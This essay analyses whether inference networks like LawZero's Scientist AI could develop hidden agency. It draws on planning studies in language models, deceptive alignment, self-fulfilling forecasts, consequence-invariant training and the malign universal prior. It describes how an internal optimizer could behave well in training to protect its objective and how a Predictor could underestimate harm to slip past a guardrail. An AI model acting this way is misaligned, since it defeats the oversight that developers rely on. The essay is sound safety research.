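In the first experiment to test their model, Baker and colleagues asked 16 participants to watch 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and rate how likely each goal was. The model that best matched their ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. In one maze, the dot went around a wall although a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B. Participants considered B less likely in this case than when the wall had no gap. They were apparently comparing the dot's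 path with one it could have taken.

But a much simpler rule often works just as well. It uses only the latest step and assumes the dot is heading for whatever it just moved towards. Baker and colleagues note that this rule and the planning model make similar predictions for many paths, and they included more complicated paths to tell the two apart. A network trained mostly on simple paths could therefore reach a low loss without planning.

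This matters for the Scientist AI because much of its evidence would come from people. Its designers want to record most ordinary sources as claims somebody made, leaving the Predictor to estimate whether each claim is true. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. An independent laboratory would have a 90% chance of announcing that the drug works if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so an announcement raises the probability to 90%. A salesperson might have a 99% chance of making the same announcement if the drug works and a 90% chance if it doesn't, which raises the probability only to 52%. To estimate the salesperson's figures, the Predictor has to work out what someone who wants to sell the drug would say.

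Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor to model people's planning and deception, so representations of plans inside it would be a sign of accurate prediction. This leaves open whether those representations would also make the network an agent.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models provide the best evidence on whether predicting people leads a network to plan. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in recorded text. This stage uses the same cross-entropy loss as an inference network and gives them no search to copy.

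In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks rhyme words in advance. Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount the experiment in *What's the plan?* (2026). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations at the line break represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green", although it didn't rhyme.

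The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" matters more than the change of rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using the example "The capital of Texas". After these words, a model may already represent Austin, and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". But the model doesn't need to know the city to predict that the next word is "is". Hanna and Ameisen therefore reserve the term "planning" for a form of look-ahead in which the representation of a later word also shapes the words that lead up to it.

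However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning is weak evidence about inference networks. After learning to predict text, the model went through further training that included reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for how a whole answer turns out. The planning may have come from that stage. Outside researchers also can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

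### Planning without reinforcement learning

Developers often release an open model both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer requests. If planning appears in the base model, the later training can't have created it. The base model is much closer to an inference network than the instruction-tuned model is, but it is not a perfect control, since its training text may include writing by models that had reinforcement learning.

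Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including base versions. To steer a model towards a rhyme sound, they averaged its activations at the end of lines with that sound, subtracted the average for lines with another sound, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. In one example, without steering, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

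They then tested whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second line, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance, although the prompt no longer called for a rhyme. Base models also showed signs of planning, but these were generally weaker than in instruction-tuned models, and base models rhymed less reliably.

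The steering results alone would be less convincing, because for most models steering worked only at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Changing the activations there may have the same effect as changing the word. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering also worked clearly at the line break, where the model must have stored the rhyme for later use. Steering at the line break also worked in the base versions of both models, so instruction tuning isn't the source of that mechanism.

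Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a model can have information about a coming rhyme at the line break of a couplet without using it. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break. The probes did well on the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer. These models instead went back to the first line's last word when they needed the rhyme.

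A model can thus write good couplets without choosing a rhyme early. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters do this. How the second line will end has little influence on how the model begins it. Near the end of the line, the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line and finds a word that fits. When the researchers swapped the rhyme sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words these models wrote before the rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did.

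This seems to conflict with the preparation that Maar and colleagues found in every model, but the two results are compatible if most of the preparation happens just before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found a few cases in which a representation of "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that bring the rhyme into the second line, and these usually affect word choice only near the end of that line. Planning two or three words ahead is common enough to measure, but open models of this size seem to rarely plan a whole line.

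Shorter plans are easier to demonstrate. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Qwen-3 14B represents "accountant" at this point and usually picks "an". Suppressing that representation made "an" less likely. In smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a", making the representation five times stronger often helped correct the mistake. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more often than their instruction-tuned versions, but Hanna and Ameisen traced the mechanism only in the instruction-tuned ones.

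The instruction-tuned models did much better on a similar task. They had to complete a sentence about five dogs, four of which had left, and choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the large amount of mathematics in instruction-tuning data. Further training can therefore strengthen this kind of planning on some tasks and weaken it on others.

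Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions of Gemma 2 2B more directly in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Given the couplet about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign that it had planned the last word. But it did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. When the model was choosing whether to write a comma, it already represented the "1" that would come several symbols later. Without that representation, it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

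The researchers examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved and identified 13 in which it planned and 11 in which it improvised. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was planning for the right symbol and a wrong one at the same time, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it produced the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The numbers are small, and the method couldn't classify the other 36 tasks, but the conclusion agrees with the steering results from other base models.

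### How often would planning pay?

The choice between "a" and "an" shows why looking ahead can improve text prediction. The writer usually had a noun in mind, and the network has to infer it. Suppose the noun is "accountant" with probability 70%, "auditor" with 10% and "bookkeeper" with 20%. The probability of "an" is then 80%, and predicting this gives an average loss of 0.50 nats. A network that ignored the noun and always gave "an" a probability of 15% would have an average loss of 1.55 nats on such sentences. The 80% is a posterior predictive probability, calculated by averaging over unknowns that include the writer's intended noun. When the network later generates text, the representation it used to infer a writer's plan serves as its own plan.

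Most inference networks have no later output to prepare for. A PFN that returns a single distribution, for example, has no use for planning its own answers. A network that writes out an explanation piece by piece, such as a GFlowNet or the Explainer, is more like a language model. Its first choice should depend on which complete explanations will still be possible afterwards.

Planning may also help a model less in training than it would in use. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate mechanism for each kind of preparation, so it emerges only after easier ways of reducing the loss run out. They also cite other researchers' argument that a language model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. A model that learns by reinforcement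 from its own output does have to continue from its mistakes, so it may have more reason to plan. An inference network that learns from a simulator's examples does not, just like the base language model.

Greater scale, however, makes planning more likely. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and Ma and Rui found that the rhyme was easier to decode at the line break in larger models of all three families. A large inference network, trained until only its hardest errors remained, would have more capacity for look-ahead and more reason to use it.

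The chess results show that look-ahead fits into a single pass, but not how common it is, even in chess. Jenner and colleagues tested only the 2.5% of their puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Nobody has measured the corresponding share for an inference task. It could be close to zero for a network that forecasts temperatures, but a network that has to explain what people say and do would regularly need to infer their plans.

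## Which differences matter for hidden agency?

Leela looks ahead through chess moves, and none of the studies found a representation of anything outside the game. A network could become far better at this kind of look-ahead and still have no goal outside the game.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways an internal optimizer can become a safety problem. Training may produce one when the programmers expected no optimization, and its search may then lead to extreme outputs they never intended. Even if the programmers are content to have an internal optimizer, its objective may differ from the one they trained it on. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans well, but in a home with a potted plant it may vacuum up the soil. They are most concerned about objectives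 and search procedures that carry over to the real world, and Leela's do not.

Their worst case is deceptive alignment, in which an internal optimizer behaves well during training to protect its own objective. Suppose a program crosses a small grid five times, and training ends after the second crossing. The programmers want it to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first crossing, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two crossings and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. The program can follow this strategy only if its objective covers what happens after its weights change, and if it can represent what training rewards and predict that training will end.

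A network trained on human text could pick up what it needs to know about training. It is harder to see why the network would care about later crossings. Hubinger and colleagues think the most likely cause is a training setup in which actions in one episode affect later episodes. A simulator that draws each example independently has no such effects, so caring about them would not lower the network's loss.

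### The differences in order of relevance

A difference between the two kinds of training matters for hidden agency if it makes an objective about the outside world useful during training or gives a network the means to pursue one.

| Difference | AlphaZero | Inference network trained on a simulator | Relevance to hidden agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards effects | Yes, within the game | No | Very high |
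| Outputs influence what they predict | Yes | Not in training, but possibly in use | High if later outcomes affect training |
| Network influences its own data | Yes | Usually not | High if the data come from the real world |
| State persists between queries | Through the board | Only if queries include earlier answers | Moderate |
| One correct output | Not always | Yes, unless the evidence has probability zero | Limited |
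| An opponent | Yes | No | Low |

Rewarding effects comes first because it directly favors an objective about those effects. AlphaZero's training rewards only effects on the board. Suppose a company used the same training loop for negotiation, with signed contracts in place of won games. An internal search that predicted how people would react to each offer would then raise the network's score. A forecaster trained on records of past negotiations might represent the same reactions, but its training would reward it only for predicting what happened.

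Imitation is another possible source of agency. LawZero argues that language models first pick up goal-directed behaviour from text that people wrote in pursuit of their goals, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens it. A network that learns from simulated coins has no such behaviour to copy. The Scientist AI would learn from human text, which is one reason its designers want to record most of that text as claims somebody made.

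### Forecasts that make themselves true

In a summary of an interview with Bengio, Wiblin compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. But unlike a rain forecast, a forecast that a bank will fail can affect the outcome by causing customers to withdraw their money.

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a forecast of 99% would start a panic in which it fails 99% of the time. Either forecast is correct once published. But the average loss is 0.33 for the forecast of 10% and 0.06 for the forecast of 99%, because the outcome is more certain after a panic. Developers who kept whichever forecaster had the lowest loss on later events would favour the one that causes the panic. Rewarding accuracy can therefore reward a forecaster for changing what happens. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that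 an AI maximizing its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable.

In an example from their 2026 paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If a forecaster publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be upward, that becomes the actual probability. The forecaster could pull the number towards 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. All its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so comparing them with the outcomes would not expose the steering.

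LawZero's solution is to ask the network how probable the event would be if the system published the forecast $q$. For the bank, the answer is 10% when $q$ is 10% and 99% when $q$ is 99%. Each of these hypothetical questions has one correct answer. Ordinary code around the network, rather than the network itself, chooses which forecast to publish, using rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, which in this case is 10%. They also say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

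### Choosing data and keeping state

AlphaZero's network influences the games it learns from, but those games contain only legal moves. A system that chose its own measurements in the real world could influence its training data in more ways. If it were rewarded for predicting those measurements, it could score well by having its thermometer put in iced water, which stays at 0°C.

Fornasiere and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to have no drive to seek new data. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, it would average over them. But Bengio and colleagues also want to train a separate network to propose informative experiments. This network's reward would come from results simulated from the current theories, and people would decide which experiments to run. Training the network on real experimental results would remove much of this protection, because it could then earn more reward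 by influencing how the experiments turn out.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also argued that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, and that a network that starts afresh with every query has none. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the weights persist and could encode the same goal for every query. Leela's network can make progress towards checkmate without storing a plan between moves, because each new position contains the results of its earlier moves. A Predictor would be in a similar situation if its queries included a conversation history or news reports about its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues recognize this possibility and propose leaving references to the AI out of the queries, or stipulating that its answer will have no effect.

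Starting afresh on each query does make elaborate planning harder. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network with memory can store intermediate results and continue a long calculation later. A network without memory has to finish in a single pass or rely on what the query contains.

### What a unique optimum prevents

Bengio and colleagues rely on a unique correct answer to keep hidden processes from steering the output. But that uniqueness constrains only a network that has reached the optimum, and training penalizes small deviations very little.

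Suppose a guardrail checks proposed actions and blocks any with at least a 1% chance of causing harm. If the posterior probability of harm is 1.1% and the network outputs 0.9%, the guardrail allows the action, but the network's expected loss on that question rises by only 0.0002. If the posterior probability is 20%, outputting 0.9% raises the expected loss by 0.45. But if such questions make up one in a million training examples, even this error raises the average loss by less than 0.000001.

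A chess network's freedom to choose between two winning moves is harmless if the network has no goal that the choice would affect. Having only one correct output therefore limits what a hidden agent could do, but has little effect on whether one develops.

### Why an opponent matters less than it seems

The Sokoban agents learned to generate and select plans without an opponent, and a planner acting alone prefers some outcomes to others just as a chess player does. An opponent therefore seems to matter mainly for deception, which requires somebody to deceive.

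Modelling an opponent doesn't turn a network into one either, since an accurate forecast of a salesperson's lie is still an honest forecast.

The situation changes if training rewards a network for defeating a real opponent. If developers trained the Explainer to propose whatever statements most often got past the Predictor's checks, it would learn the Predictor's blind spots, much as a chess player learns an opponent's weaknesses. But the problem would come from rewarding the Explainer for changing another system's judgement, so a network rewarded for persuading friendly customers would have it too.

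### LawZero's safety argument

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues bases its safety argument on consequence-invariant training. Under this rule, the loss, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions of the Predictor network must not depend on the effects of its deployed answers. The network can still learn to predict those effects, including harmful ones. People may add later observations of an answer's effects to the data for a future Predictor, but may not use them to train or select the current one.

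The rule applies to developers' decisions as well as to code, and a business might find it hard to follow. A company would be selecting for an effect if it withdrew one version because customers disliked its forecasts and kept another they preferred.

The paper also defines the rule mathematically. Let $\sigma$ be a swap of future outcomes that leaves the past unchanged and that the prior treats as equally probable, such as exchanging up and down for the number in the example above. Let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor $Q$ with its answers swapped to match. The training loss $J$ must then satisfy

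$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

A loss that rewarded steering the number to 10 would violate this condition, because it would favour a Predictor that steers to 10 over its mirror image, which steers to −10. A loss that rewarded steering to 0 would satisfy the condition, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the mathematical condition is hard to verify from a network's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the informal rule remains open.

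The central result is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk too much, so a dangerous Predictor underestimates harm.

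The bound compares networks with similar losses. Bengio and colleagues divide all possible Predictors into bands, each covering a narrow range of losses. In every band, some fraction of randomly initialized networks is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band. At every stage of training,

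$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose that at most one in a million random networks in any band is dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most $C_{\text{bad}} = 100$. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in 10,000. Whichever band the trained network ends up in, its chance of being dangerous is at most 100 times one in a million, and averaging over the bands can't give a higher figure. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a million, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

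The harder step is arguing that both factors are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns in each conversation. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the joint probability would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm, so it could favour dangerous networks only through accidental correlations.

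### The reply on inner optimizers and the stated limits

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that an inner optimizer might develop even though nothing in the training objective rewards its goal. They reply that the bound is the same whether an inner optimizer or ordinary inaccuracy causes the errors. Sustained harm requires the same coordinated pattern in either case, and they argue that this pattern is rare in every band. They also expect the Explainer's statements to reveal goal-directed reasoning that can be put into words, but they concede that some internal beliefs might not be expressible in words.

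The argument covers only misalignment within a single Predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It uses the exact posterior to measure danger, so it depends on the assumptions that the posterior reflects the relevant hazards and that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to serious harm.

Researchers can't currently calculate either factor directly. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. Random initialization almost never produces a network with low loss, so researchers can't estimate the fraction in the most important bands by initializing networks and counting. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

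The network's starting point also matters. The 2026 design starts from random weights, whereas the short-term plan from 2025 was to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. Such a model may already have learned goal-directed behaviour, so the argument that dangerous networks are rare at the start would not apply to it.

### When useful search and danger go together

Training favours internal search when search lowers the loss, as it could for explanations that are hard to find. The argument assumes that training does not favour dangerous networks, so its bound depends on how often a network that searches is also dangerous.

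Suppose that 1% of the random networks in a band search internally, that one in a million is dangerous, and that all the dangerous ones search. If training reaches networks that search much more easily than others, every trained network in the band may search. The dangerous fraction then rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, even though no training signal rewarded harm. A tendency to find useful searches could therefore produce a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 100 by itself.

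In the bands with the lowest losses, search might be common even among random networks, because few networks that don't search would perform so well. This would affect $R_{\text{shell}}$ instead. If 90% of the networks in a band searched and 10% of those were dangerous, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 9%, and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 12 would make the bound useless.

One argument for such a link, from the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, is that a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects) is more general than a collection of heuristics, so the model that best predicts the data may be a consequentialist. One reader objected that developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate, rather than giving an existing agent the task of predicting.

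Generality is a good reason to expect search in some networks, but it doesn't explain why the search would rank hypotheses by the effects of announcing them. On recorded data, ranking them this way gives worse answers than ranking them by fit to the evidence whenever the two rankings disagree. The Sokoban agents suggest a milder failure, in which their internal standard for choosing routes differed from the training reward but still helped them solve the level. An inference network might similarly adopt a crude substitute for fit, such as preferring hypotheses that many sources repeat.

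A crude substitute could still be dangerous without any hidden agency. Suppose a network has learned to treat manufacturers' statements about their own products as true. This one flaw would make it underestimate harm in thousands of queries. If one in a million networks had the flaw, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be about one in a million, far more than $10^{-20{,}000}$. The appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges a version of this problem. The paper's estimate of rarity can fail if some harmful deviations hardly affect the loss.

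Bengio and colleagues propose taking networks with similar losses and testing whether quantities that influence training, such as gradients, predict which networks have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous property. Adding a measure of internal search to this test would show whether networks that search have the stand-in more often than others.

### Ten extra bits

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two further reasons to doubt that hidden goals would arise. One is that the prior over theories in the world model favours short ones, with each additional bit of description halving a theory's prior probability. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would therefore reduce it by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues expect a working agent to need many more bits.

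The calculation is correct for comparing one theory with another. If a plain theory and a version with ten extra bits fit the data equally well, the plain one gets 99.9% of their combined probability. But a better fit can make up for the extra length. If the longer theory gave each observation a 1% higher probability, it would catch up after about 700 observations. The length penalty is therefore effective against an agent that doesn't improve the predictions, but much less effective if the agent helps explain the data.

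The number of possible theories also grows with their length. There are 1,024 ten-bit additions, and if all were valid, together they would have as much prior probability as the plain theory. If one in eight described an agent, those theories together would have an eighth as much prior probability as the plain theory. Their combined probability therefore depends on how rare agents are among the possible additions. Bengio and colleagues may well be right that they are very rare, but the factor of 1,024 doesn't establish it.

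The penalty also applies to theories, and a network can use a theory that describes an agent without being an agent itself. Whether the network develops goals depends on its weights and training, which the prior over theories doesn't directly control.

### Can a network afford to scheme?

The other reason does concern the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that the inference machine will always be short of computing power, so working out a long-term plan to take control would make its other predictions less precise, and training would therefore remove the planning.

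This is plausible for a long calculation that never improves a prediction. But scarcity can also favour internal search, because a compact general procedure can replace a great many stored answers. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Training supplies $P$ bits in total and has to prepare the network for $N$ situations, each of which needs a different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of optimization by itself costs $f(x)$ bits. The total for each situation is then

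$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000, and a search that adds 20 bits per situation takes 400 of that to build. With 10 situations, stored heuristics provide 100 bits for each, while a network with search provides only 60 + 20, or 80. With 100 situations, heuristics provide 10 bits each and the network with search provides 6 + 20, or 26. The break-even point is 20 situations. A Predictor that has to answer questions about almost anything would face far more than 20, so search would do better, if such a search could fit into the network at all.

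Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that pressure for short descriptions favours internal optimizers, while pressure for short running times works against them. A shortage of layers, which limits running time, therefore supports Bengio and colleagues' argument, but a shortage of weights, which limits description length, may weaken it.

Limited running time also has a drawback. Any internal optimizer that does develop is more likely to pursue a simple substitute for the training objective, because working with the real one takes longer. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than responding to pain.

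Scheming may also need fewer computational resources than the argument assumes. A network that predicts people already needs some way to represent their plans, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that it could reuse that machinery for its own plans. Balef and colleagues could skip many later layers of tabular networks with little effect, so trained networks do not always depend on all their capacity. A simple rule, such as underestimating harm whenever a query mentions a particular company, needs hardly any computation.

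### Agents inside simple theories

The ten-bit argument assumes that an agent would have to be added to a theory that already works without it. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the simplest theories might already include an agent, without any extra bits. His argument concerns the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior), which assigns every possible computer program a weight as an explanation of the data and halves that weight for each additional bit of program length.

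*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument using the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A short program can specify such a world, and if it runs long enough, beings with preferences may evolve there and gain control of it. The program must also specify an output channel, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. These beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their channel reproduce that person's data for years, until their program had a high probability. After that, they could change a single forecast when it mattered.

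Suppose we want to predict the images from a camera. The correct theory has to describe the laws of physics, say in 1,000 bits, and locate the camera in the universe, say in another 300. If describing a simpler world that contains the agents took 900 bits and specifying its output channel took 200, that program would be 200 bits shorter and would start with $2^{200}$ times the weight. Nobody knows the real figures, and the dispute depends on them. The correct theory might also be able to locate the camera in fewer bits, for instance as a source of data on which people base important decisions, which would shrink or eliminate the agents' advantage.

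Another difficulty is that the agents must understand the prior well enough to exploit it, even though their world may lack the computing power to run it. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one side considers this gap a serious obstacle. The other replies that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

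No practical inference network could simulate an entire world in a forward pass, so the argument applies mainly to the ideal posterior that the network approximates. The Scientist AI's ideal posterior is fairly close to Christiano's setting, because Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper allows theories written as computer code of any length, with a prior that favours short ones. They reply that if a theory about a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The theory would also predict the harm the agent causes, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

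The reply works for a theory that explicitly describes a malicious agent in our world. It works less well for Christiano's agents, whose program would gain weight by predicting accurately and then assign a low probability to the harm it was helping to cause. A Predictor that copied this error wouldn't count as dangerous under the safety bound, because the bound measures danger by the posterior.

This also casts doubt on a 2025 claim that the Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power because it would come closer to the correct posterior. Limited computing power may be keeping theories of this kind out of its answers. If Christiano is right about the prior, a more powerful Predictor would reproduce the posterior more accurately, including the part that the agents control.
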